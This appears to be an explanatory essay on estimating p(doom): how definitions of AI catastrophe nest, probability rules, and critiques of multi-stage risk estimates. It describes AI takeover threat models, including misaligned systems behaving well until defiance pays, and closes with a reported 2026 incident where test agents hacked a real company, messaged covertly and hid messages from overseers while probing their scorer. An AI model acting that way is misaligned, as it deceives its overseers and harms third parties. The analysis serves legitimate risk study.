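# How probabilities that AI goes well fit together across different definitions of catastrophe

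## The outcomes being estimated and the rules that connect their probabilities

People who study advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will lead to disaster. This estimate, informally called p(doom), is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. People disagree about what "doom" covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, says the term usually covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and civilizational collapse, and notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom). "AI will probably go well" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that humans will not die out, that humans will stay in charge, or that the future will be about as good as it could be.

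Suppose a speaker says "99% that we survive", meaning that AI has a 1% chance of killing every human this century, and suppose that a good future requires living humans. There are then three possible outcomes: extinction, survival with a good future, and survival without one. Extinction gets 1% and the two kinds of survival share the other 99%, but her statement doesn't determine how that 99% is split. Her chance of a good future is 0% if she is certain that survivors will live under a permanent machine-run dictatorship, and 99% if she is certain that they will eventually build a good future. Either position is coherent, meaning that its credences obey the rules of probability.

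### Six outcomes

Human extinction means the death of every human, or of nearly every human if a survey's definition allows a small number of survivors. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes an example involving AI. Engineers ask a badly programmed superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer, killing everyone.

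A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10%, and humanity may recover from it. An AI-designed virus that killed one person in ten would qualify, even if the survivors rebuilt. Some definitions also set a time window. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports forecasts about AI killing at least 10% of the population within five years.

In an AI takeover, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power, whether or not humans survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes how a takeover might begin. Systems with the wrong goals behave well long after companies deploy them, because open defiance is not yet worth the risk of detection, and they act against their developers once the risk becomes worth taking.

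Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and cannot regain it. A takeover is one way this could happen, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that it need not begin with an acute disaster. Firms and ministries could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, with each handover sensible on its own, until nobody can take them back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates "strict" loss of control, where nobody can ever contain the harm, from "bounded" loss of control, which people can eventually reverse. An AI system that evades its operators for a month before they shut it down is a bounded case and is not evidence of permanent disempowerment.

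Existential catastrophe, the broadest of the standard terms, means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The usual example that doesn't involve extinction is an oppressive world regime that uses advanced technology to stay in power forever.

In a value-corrupting outcome, people or their successors survive, but the values that steer the future are wrong or degraded, and much of what could have been good never comes about. Convergence Analysis, a research group, collects several examples from the philosopher Toby Ord. In one, the world never recognises some serious form of injustice. In another, humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, because it has not understood how much less valuable they are. Such outcomes are hard to count because they can happen without anyone objecting at the time, so a forecaster cannot rely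 on news reports to identify them.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

Most disagreement about the word "existential" is about what humanity must lose for a risk to count. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted these with "endurable" risks, from which humanity could recover, and counted even a Nazi-style Reich as endurable if it lasted only a decade. He sorted existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but never develops into something greater), shrieks (an advanced civilization realises only a narrow band of what is desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilization gradually and irrevocably loses what we value). Superintelligence with faulty goals appears both as a bang, in which it kills everybody,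 and as a shriek, in which it takes over and carries out those goals, so the same cause can lead to different existential outcomes.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition to cover intelligent life from Earth dying out prematurely or permanently losing most of its potential for "desirable future development". The four classes became human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He also borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why this category should be singled out. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most people think the step from peace to 99% is the bigger one, but Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger, because only that step eliminates all later history.

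*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) gives the shortest definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This means getting locked into a bad set of futures through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. A terrible dark age does not count if it ends. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, and an outcome can count even if a remote chance of recovery remains. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then permanently freezing the world as it is today, for instance by irrevocably giving up technological progress, would also be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to leave us much as we are forever may therefore be describing a catastrophe in Ord's sense, even if she means to be reassuring.

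IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that writers more often use "existential risk" for scenarios in which humanity dies out, which excludes every outcome that humanity survives.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) identifies four broad approaches to defining the term. The simplest equates existential catastrophe with extinction. She refines this to "premature" extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, and replaces "the human species" with Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The resulting definition is too narrow because it omits permanent dictatorship and the collapse of civilization without recovery.

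Another approach defines an existential catastrophe by realised value, as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition is easy to grasp, but nobody can be sure on the day after a totalitarian takeover whether a catastrophe has happened, because the takeover does not count as one if the regime falls in ten years.

Greaves leans towards a third approach, expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. In its basic form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

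E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value given present evidence, and E[V | C] is its expected value if C happens. X is immediate and painless extinction, so the bracket on the right is everything humanity has to lose. The choice of the fraction α is a judgement. Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable.

Conditioning on C in "V | C" can count evidence of a catastrophe as a catastrophe. Suppose AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows this until the public finds out. Learning it sharply lowers the expected value of the future, so the formula classes the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Intuitively, though, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and the discovery was only bad news. To fix this, Greaves proposes asking what the event would cause rather than what it would indicate,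 an operation philosophers call counterfactual imaging.

The last approach, loss of potential, is used by Bostrom and Ord, and it depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves's test case is a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of eventually being overthrown. The best future is still possible in that case, but very unlikely. She concludes that potential, properly defined, is equivalent to expected value.

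The same beliefs about the world can give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, depending on the definition. Suppose a forecaster gives that dictatorship a 10% chance and sees no other threat. His probability of existential catastrophe is 10% on the expected-value definition, 9.9% on the realised-value definition (because the regime lasts in 99 cases out of 100), and 0% if potential means the best future still possible.

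Under the expected-value definition, whether a future counts as a catastrophe depends on how pessimistic a person already was. This follows from a simple model in Greaves's paper. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a poor one 10 and extinction 0. Someone who thinks good and poor futures equally likely has an expected value of 55. If the poor future arrives, that value falls by 45, or 82%. Someone already 95% sure of the poor future has an expected value of 14.5 and loses only 4.5, or 31%. With α at 50%, the poor future is therefore a catastrophe for the first person but not for the second. Pessimists' p(doom) figures are likely to be hard to interpret under this definition.

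### Which events contain others

One event contains another if the second cannot happen without the first. Two events overlap if they can happen together but each can also happen alone. The table applies these definitions to the pairs that people most often confuse.

| Pair | Relation | Cases that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and existential catastrophe | Extinction lies inside, as writers usually define the terms | A permanent dictatorship is existential and leaves people alive |
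| Extinction and a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% | Extinction lies inside, unless a time window shuts it out | A population that dwindles over centuries may never lose 10% in five years |
| Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe | Overlap | A tenth of humanity dies and the rest rebuild; a lock-in kills nobody |
| AI takeover and extinction | Overlap | AI rulers keep humans alive; terrorists use an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone |
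| AI takeover and permanent disempowerment | Overlap | Humans win power back after a takeover; humans hand power over gradually and never recover it |
| AI takeover and existential catastrophe | Overlap | AIs with good values take over; a human dictator uses AI to rule forever |

AI takeover and the end of the world are separate outcomes, and most of the confusion comes from treating them as one. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* discusses what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their makers did not intend, took over. Whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe is a separate question. Carlsmith put 95% on the premise that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity would be one, though he admitted that he had not thought about this premise very much. The remaining 5% covers the chance that the AIs would build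 something worthwhile, whether because intelligent systems converge on similar goals, because the AIs turn out to be conscious and live well, or because their training partly worked. He doubted that intelligent AIs would adopt the right goals simply because those goals are right.

Greaves goes further in a footnote, saying that even a takeover by AIs without feelings, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if those AIs went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. On that view, the extinction of the biological species is not always an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts all premature human extinction as existential catastrophe, even where it is relatively benign, but he defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so humanity would not have gone extinct if it had worthy machine successors. Ord also does not intend "humanity" to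 exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* examines the passage where he says so. In surveys and newspapers, "human extinction" means the death of people. A reader who takes an extinction figure from one source and an existential figure from another has to check that both use "human" in the same sense.

The 99% speaker's upper limit on the chance of a good future depends on the claim that such a future needs living humans, and the same check applies to that claim. If a future with flourishing machines and no humans also counted as good, her chance of a good future could reach 100%.

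Extinction and permanent disempowerment need similar care. Read literally, disempowerment includes extinction, because dead people have no influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the two as separate endpoints, alongside irreversible collapse and recoverable catastrophe. That works as long as "disempowerment" there means that people are alive but have no power. Extinction also overlaps with value-corrupting outcomes in one case, Ord's scenario in which humans are gone and unfeeling machines are successors of a sort.

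Plausible orderings can be wrong for the same reason. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used past events to set rough starting probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He found that the expected degree of AGI control over the world was far higher than the probability of human extinction, and wrote that existential risk should fall somewhere between the two. The lower limit holds because human extinction is one form of existential catastrophe. The upper limit may be a sensible guess, but it doesn't have to hold, because a human dictatorship could ruin the future without AGI in control, and a benign AGI could be in control without ruining it.

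### Cause and deadline

Two forecasters can agree on the outcome and still be estimating different events, because an event is also defined by its cause and its deadline. Carlsmith defines his event unusually explicitly, as an existential catastrophe by 2070 that comes from AI systems seeking power in ways their makers did not intend. He excludes cases where AI gives the wrong humans power and cases where AI systems have bad goals but do not seek power. He estimated the probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

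Bostrom's 2002 figure is higher but compatible with that. He thought it misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he meant a disaster from any cause, from nanotechnology to nuclear war, and he gave no deadline. In 2013 he described estimates of 10–20% as fairly typical among people who had examined total existential risk over the century. A person could consistently assign 5% to an existential disaster from power-seeking AI by 2070, 15% to one from any cause by 2100, and 25% to one from any cause at any time, because each event includes the one before it.

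Deadlines can also apply to different moments in a catastrophe. When Ord estimates risks over the next hundred years, he counts a slow catastrophe from its point of no return. If humanity seals its fate in 2090 and the last person dies in 2150, an existential catastrophe has happened this century but extinction has not. If the deadlines differ, extinction may no longer be a subset of existential catastrophe. For example, a forecaster may reasonably give extinction at any date a higher probability than existential catastrophe by 2070. If extinction has no deadline and need not be premature, its probability is close to 100% because of the eventual heat death of the universe, and "99% that we survive" is false.

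### The rules in words and symbols

Write P(A) for the probability of an event A. If A lies inside B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B)

because every way for A to happen is also a way for B to happen. This rule alone catches a good share of the mistakes people make with p(doom).

If A and B exclude each other, their probabilities add up: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). A list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen is a partition, and its probabilities sum to 100%. Where A and B overlap, simple addition counts the shared part twice, and the correct formula is

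P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

In Bostrom's 2002 paper, the "direct" way to estimate the chance of success is to give each kind of disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. This is correct only if no two of the disasters can both happen. If the list includes a nuclear war that ends civilization and a disease that then kills the survivors, the subtraction would count futures with both disasters twice and underestimate the chance of success.

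For two events together the rule is multiplication, with a condition:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

"B given A" means the probability of B if A has happened. Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. He gave 65% to people being able to build suitably capable, planning and strategically aware AI systems by 2070 at a feasible cost, and 80% to there being strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. These five probabilities multiply to 5.4%. He gave 95% to such disempowerment being an existential catastrophe, which brings the total to 5.1%. The difference, about 0.3 percentage points, is his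 probability that this route leads to disempowerment that is not an existential catastrophe.

A shorter version in his appendix shows multiplication and addition working together. It has three premises: such systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%, given the first), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on an existential scale (20%, given both). That produces a partition with four outcomes:

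- The systems do not become possible: 35%.
- They become possible, but safe ones are not much harder to build: 65% × 65% = 42.25%.
- Safe ones are much harder to build, but no such catastrophe follows: 65% × 35% × 80% = 18.2%.
- Catastrophe: 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.55%.

The lines sum to 100%, and the three without this kind of catastrophe sum to about 95%. Although the arithmetic is exact, the inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith warned that when judging a later premise, people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. He also warned that reluctance to give any premise a very high probability lowers the product of a long chain of premises. When he tried low and high values for his six premises, the resulting probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

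A chain also covers only its own route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the point about disempowerment: the kind that follows a civilization-scale catastrophe sits on one branch of the calculation, and the gradual kind needs a branch of its own. With D for permanent disempowerment and C for the catastrophe,

P(D) = P(C) × P(D given C) + P(not C) × P(D given not C)

To use invented numbers, if the catastrophe has a probability of 10% and leads to disempowerment 30% of the time, that branch contributes 3%. If gradual disempowerment has a 10% chance when no catastrophe happens, which is 90% of the time, the other branch contributes 9%. The total probability of disempowerment is then 12%, which is higher than the probability of the catastrophe itself. Three quarters of that total comes from the branch without a catastrophe, which someone who worries only about dramatic disasters would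 miss.

Often a speaker gives two probabilities and nothing about how the events are related. The rules still confine the overlap:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

with 0 as the floor if the left side is negative. The upper limit is containment again, since "A and B" lies inside each of them. The lower limit holds because P(A or B) cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to an AI takeover and 10% to a global catastrophe. The chance of both is somewhere from 0% to 10%, so the chance of at least one is between 20% and 30%, and the chance of avoiding both is between 70% and 80%. It is tempting to multiply 20% by 10% and report 2% for both. That assumes that a takeover makes mass death no more likely, which is hard to believe.

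### What an incoherent pair of prices costs

The traditional argument for applying these rules to events that nobody has ever observed uses bets. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a narrow event, that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity because people could not control it. He gives 5% to a wider event, that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity for any reason. These two figures were the median answers in a survey of AI researchers. Each seems reasonable on its own.

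At those credences, he should be willing to buy a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the narrow event happens, and to sell a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the wider event happens. A bookmaker takes both trades, which leaves the man $5 down. Three things can then happen.

| What happens | He collects | He pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| The wider event only | $0 | $100 | −$105 |
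| Both events | $100 | $100 | −$5 |

The narrow event cannot happen without the broad one, so there is no fourth row in which he comes out ahead. He loses at least $5 in every case, and the bookmaker can arrange this without having any opinion about AI. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book.

The two probabilities are inconsistent even if the person refuses to bet, and even though nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction. The wider event consists of the narrow one plus every case where AI destroys or disempowers humanity for some other reason. If the wider event has a probability of 5% and the narrow one has a probability of 10%, those other cases must have a probability of −5%, which is impossible. He can raise the wider figure to at least 10%, lower the narrow one to at most 5%, or set both to the same figure in between. The rules don't determine which, so he has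 to choose based on what he believes about AI.

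## The view that AI will very probably not kill or disempower humanity

Some people who have studied AI risk closely put the chance of disaster at a few percent or less. Many of them expect very capable AI and take the danger seriously, but they think humanity has several lines of defence, all of which would have to fail for disaster to happen.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an unusually explicit version of this case. He put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6% in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. He also called it insane to run a 2.6% risk, and thought his readers were more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence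 than in a car crash.

### Why the optimists expect the defences to hold

Bentham's Bulldog starts with ordinary training, such as the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that developers already use. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. He expects enough of this to produce a system with roughly the character its trainers wanted. He rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training with evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced humans who use contraception. Evolution favoured organisms that happened to reproduce, whether or not they cared about reproducing, and it couldn't plan ahead. Trainers can aim directly at friendly motives, test a model in many unusual settings, and penalise any move towards killing or disempowering people especially heavily. He added that if ordinary training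 produced models that wanted to take over, today's models should already be considering it in their written reasoning, because they aren't yet good at hiding it, but nobody had seen them do so.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disputes this evidence. Several chatbots have behaved badly in public, and he thinks the rest look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much harm. When he put this to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger partly agreed, saying that the models weren't so much nice as not agentic, meaning that they didn't really pursue goals. Harms also objects that human ratings reward whatever the raters approve of, so a model trained on slaveholders' approval would have learned to argue for slavery. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that people can't correct a misaligned system after it has taken control, so developers must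 succeed on the first critical try. They describe a consensus that RLHF won't work for AI that outperforms humans at every job, but the optimists evidently disagree.

If ordinary training fails, researchers have other tools. They can put a model in the same situation repeatedly, examine its internal workings, offer it fake chances to seize power, and train it to be risk-averse and unambitious. They can also have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason why AI shouldn't become able to solve alignment before it becomes dangerous, and expects people to be able to check its work.

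Both defences are stronger if capabilities rise gradually, because developers can learn from weaker systems before they depend on stronger ones. Competition may also help. *My AI vibes are shifting* argues that the more companies have a credible market share, the easier it is for governments to stop any one of them from deploying a world-destroying system. It adds that Tesla has no army and that no company has been as powerful as the East India Company since that company fell. Growiec and Prettner instead expect one system to dominate its rivals, because anyone with the hardware can copy software at no cost, so small differences between systems would compound.

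An AI that will eventually attempt a takeover must first go through a period when it has the motive but not the ability. Bentham's Bulldog expects something dramatic to go wrong in that period, such as a botched grab for power or a scheme that kills many people, and he thinks governments would then probably shut AI down. He cites Chernobyl, after which countries turned against nuclear power despite its very low risks. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to kill everyone doesn't make clumsy mistakes, so any warning would come from a much weaker system and might not lead to action against superintelligence. They point out that covid didn't lead governments to tighten laboratory safety. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people would react far more strongly to a new technology that had just killed millions.

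Overpowering humanity may also be hard, even for an AI much smarter than we are. John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world just by thinking, especially without a body. Besides intelligence, conquering civilisations had armies and could run huge numbers of experiments. A superintelligence might need experiments that it couldn't run in secret, and there may be no cheap technology that kills everyone. Bentham's Bulldog gives this defence a 20% chance of holding and relies on it much less than on alignment. He lowered his estimate from 30% after learning that a powerful model could probably run on a PC.

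### The 2.6% estimate, stage by stage

He estimates the probability that each defence would prevent disaster if all the earlier ones have failed. The last column shows what share of all possible futures ends at each stage.

| What prevents disaster | Probability, if nothing earlier did | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 63% |
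| Other alignment methods work | 70% | 18.9% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 4.9% |
| The AI cannot kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 0.6% |
| Nothing | | 2.6% |

The last row is the product of the five probabilities of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

Harms asked the author what the stages meant. The first covers all time until "the very distant future", so the estimate has no practical deadline. The first stage also includes the possibility of a global ban, which MIRI wants. Harms objects to treating the chance that people will stop as a reason to think the danger is small. Leaving out the first stage gives a 2.9% probability of disaster if someone builds superintelligence, which is the fairer comparison with the book's claim.

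The other 97.4% is the author's probability that misaligned AI doesn't kill or disempower everyone, not that AI goes well. In Harms's paraphrase, which the author accepted, AIs that count as aligned could still destabilise the world economy or drive 3% of people insane. The 97.4% also includes futures in which people shut the AI down, even if the incident that alerted them killed people, and futures in which people use obedient AI to kill or subjugate everyone else.

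The author separately estimates an 8% or so chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment, three times his figure for misalignment. He doesn't say how far the two events overlap, so the chance of at least one is between 8% and 10.6%, and the chance of escaping both is roughly 89% to 92%. The 8% covers only "the near future" and could only rise over a longer period, so even this range is generous. He also thinks most of the value at stake is lost in futures where people survive but do much worse than they could have, and he gives no probability for those futures.

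### Eleven claims and three discounts

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, reached almost the same number by a very different method. He estimated the probability of AI dooming humanity by 2040, which he described as the death of "you and everybody you love". He considered eleven possible reasons not to expect doom, collected by Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates. He gave a 15% probability that AGI would not arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness, 50% that AI would not try to conquer the universe, and 20% that researchers would be able to align superintelligence. Together, the eleven claims left him with a 30.63% probability of doom.

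He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave much lower figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials were behaving as though the risk was small:

30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%

His reasoning about AI itself had therefore made him more than ten times as pessimistic as Bentham's Bulldog, before the discounts lowered his estimate. He called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. Applying them to the odds would have given about 3.8%. A bigger problem is that the discounts may overlap. Superforecasters know that past prophecies failed and can see companies carrying on, so their low figures may already reflect the other two considerations.

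Robins later raised his estimate. In a debate over the same claims, he moved from 3% to 8%, according to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles at the End*. In August 2026, he called his earlier discounting "completely wrong" in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). He dropped the factor for failed prophecies, partly because cranks had made most of them and partly because nobody would be around to record a correct one. He also dropped the factor for developers and officials, calling his earlier trust in them politically naive. He kept the superforecasters' estimate, giving 60% weight to their 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%, which produced the 17.42%. However, their figure was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't the event he was estimating. The estimate from his own reasoning about AI had changed much less, rising to 42.22% from 37.5% in the version of the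 earlier article that he now cites.

In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a far lower figure of below 0.01% and said doom was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. He argues that superintelligent machines will have no built-in desire for self-preservation. He has also called a "hard takeoff", in which AI leaps far beyond human ability almost at once, "utterly impossible". *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* includes a milder reading of his position, in which the problem looks manageable in several ways and today's risk is very low, so people can push ahead and reconsider if things look bleak. On that reading he relies on gradual progress and useful warnings, as Bentham's Bulldog does. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that by September 2026 LeCun was saying that any number was a wild guess but that doom was "a lot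 less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison allows a much wider range than "below 0.01%", since it only requires his figure to be well below his probability of nuclear war.

### Where chains of stages go wrong

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the typical error in estimates like the 2.6%, and Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog commits it in all three forms.

One form is forgetting what people would have learned by the time a late stage arrives. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than people hoped, so other methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of the two alignment stages works 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 45% if it is hard. This averages to the 70% in the table. But if ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard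 rises from 50% to 92%, so the next stage works only 49% of the time. Accounting for this raises the overall probability of disaster from 2.6% to 4.4%.

Bentham's Bulldog says he did condition each stage on the failure of the earlier ones, and that alignment still looks reasonably likely to work after ordinary training fails. He also points out that people make the opposite mistake, accepting an argument with many steps without multiplying the probabilities. Harms replies that saying "given the earlier stages" doesn't guarantee that someone has really imagined a world where those stages failed. He particularly criticizes Bentham's Bulldog for taking an "outside view" of each stage, meaning a rough figure that reflects general uncertainty, because each stage concerns a very specific situation.

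Another form is leaving out routes, which then count as zero unless someone adds them separately. Bentham's Bulldog did add one, his 8% for misuse. Harms lists others. A single rogue superintelligence might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life, even if the vast majority of AIs were aligned. People might gradually lose power to AI, or sacrifice their humanity to keep up with it. There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. Growiec and Prettner, whose analysis concentrates on takeover, say that accidents and deliberate misuse make the total risk higher.

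The remaining form is the one Carlsmith warned about, people's reluctance to give any stage a very high probability. Five stages at 80% each multiply to 33%, and twenty multiply to about 1%, so an author who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. The same method can make survival look improbable. In Harms's example, humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Giving each year a 99% chance of survival sounds reassuring, but

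0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

which leaves a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The arithmetic is fine, but the later years deserve different numbers. People who had lived alongside superintelligence for fifty years would probably have learned how to do it safely, so their chance of surviving the next year should be well above 99%. Failing to update makes doom look too likely in this chain and too unlikely in the five-stage one.

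Some survey evidence suggests that splitting the risk into stages lowers people's estimates, but not by enough to explain the gap between optimists and pessimists. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay, asked 42 people for probabilities at each of six stages based on Carlsmith's model, and for a direct estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if someone invents AGI. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while the average probabilities for the stages multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 people who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. According to the essay, some respondents understood the questions differently, and the survey can't show which method was more accurate.

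The essay's estimate was much lower, at about 1.6%. It treated each stage as uncertain over a wide range and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. One very low stage is enough to make the whole product low, so low-risk worlds outnumber high-risk ones. This doesn't by itself justify a low credence in catastrophe, because that credence should match the average risk across the possible worlds. If two independent stages are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the average is 25%, the same as if both stages were at 50%. The essay also warns that its result holds only if catastrophe requires every step in the series.

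### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a careful estimate may rest on a mistake. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out, a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a reader should use is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

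Suppose an argument concludes that the risk from AI is 0.1%. A reader is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it were not. Her probability should be

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%

or about 0.6%, six times the argument's own figure. More than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the 0.1% would make little difference.

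Ord and colleagues made this point about global catastrophic risks in general, using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world as their test case. To argue that the chance of error should be taken seriously, they cite studies of how often researchers make mistakes. One estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues also separate three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. The calculation in the five-stage estimate is correct, so the serious doubts concern the model, especially whether the list of stages is complete and whether each probability takes the earlier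 failures into account.

The correction matters most for very low estimates. With the same 5% doubt and the same 10% fallback, the 2.6% estimate rises only to about 3%, but one of 0.01% rises to about 0.5%. To keep his probability below 0.01%, LeCun would have to be more than 99.9% sure of his reasons, or think the risk was tiny even if they were wrong. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the asymmetry. In his example, someone who starts at 1% comes to give 90% to that figure being correct, 8% to no risk and 2% to a 30% risk, and so should move up to 1.5%.

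Allowing for error tends to raise an estimate that is close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. This answers an optimist who objects that an error might just as easily have made the estimate too high, which Ord and colleagues agree is true in general. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%, so it also counts against people who are nearly certain of doom.

The optimists' better reply is that 10% may be too high a risk to assume if their argument for safety is flawed. A flaw in the argument is not itself a reason to expect disaster, and other defences may still hold. If the risk in that case is 1% instead, the total is 0.145%, not much above the original 0.1%. Independent arguments also help, because if two reasons to expect survival each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. But reasons that share an assumption are not independent,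 and several of the optimists' reasons assume that future systems will resemble present ones.

Optimists also have reasons not to move all the way to the pessimists' estimates. Bentham's Bulldog says that the people he respects who give high estimates of the risk tend to hold unusual views on other questions too, and that deferring to such people about earlier existential risks would have worked out badly. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* suggests that its experts gave higher estimates because only people already very worried about AI spend the time to become experts.

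### What the incidents of 2026 change

Bentham's Bulldog wrote his review before July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

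This weakens the case for alignment by ordinary training. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, and it is now harder to argue that AI systems would have shown signs of dangerous scheming if they were prone to it. Robins lowered his credence that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, partly because systems had hacked outside databases and hidden messages from their overseers while admitting that this was wrong, though he called that evidence fairly weak. An optimist can answer that the agents were pursuing a test score and did not try to rule anyone, and that developers can change what their tests reward. A pessimist will say that an AI that breaks into a company to learn about its score has exactly the kind of unintended goal that worried her.

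Optimists can point to a real response at the warning stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Robins reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help slow development. He raised his credence that people would identify and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, because risks now seem more likely to emerge step by step than all at once. The wider public was also paying attention by September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, with lawmakers and investors asking why companies were racing to build something their own staff feared.

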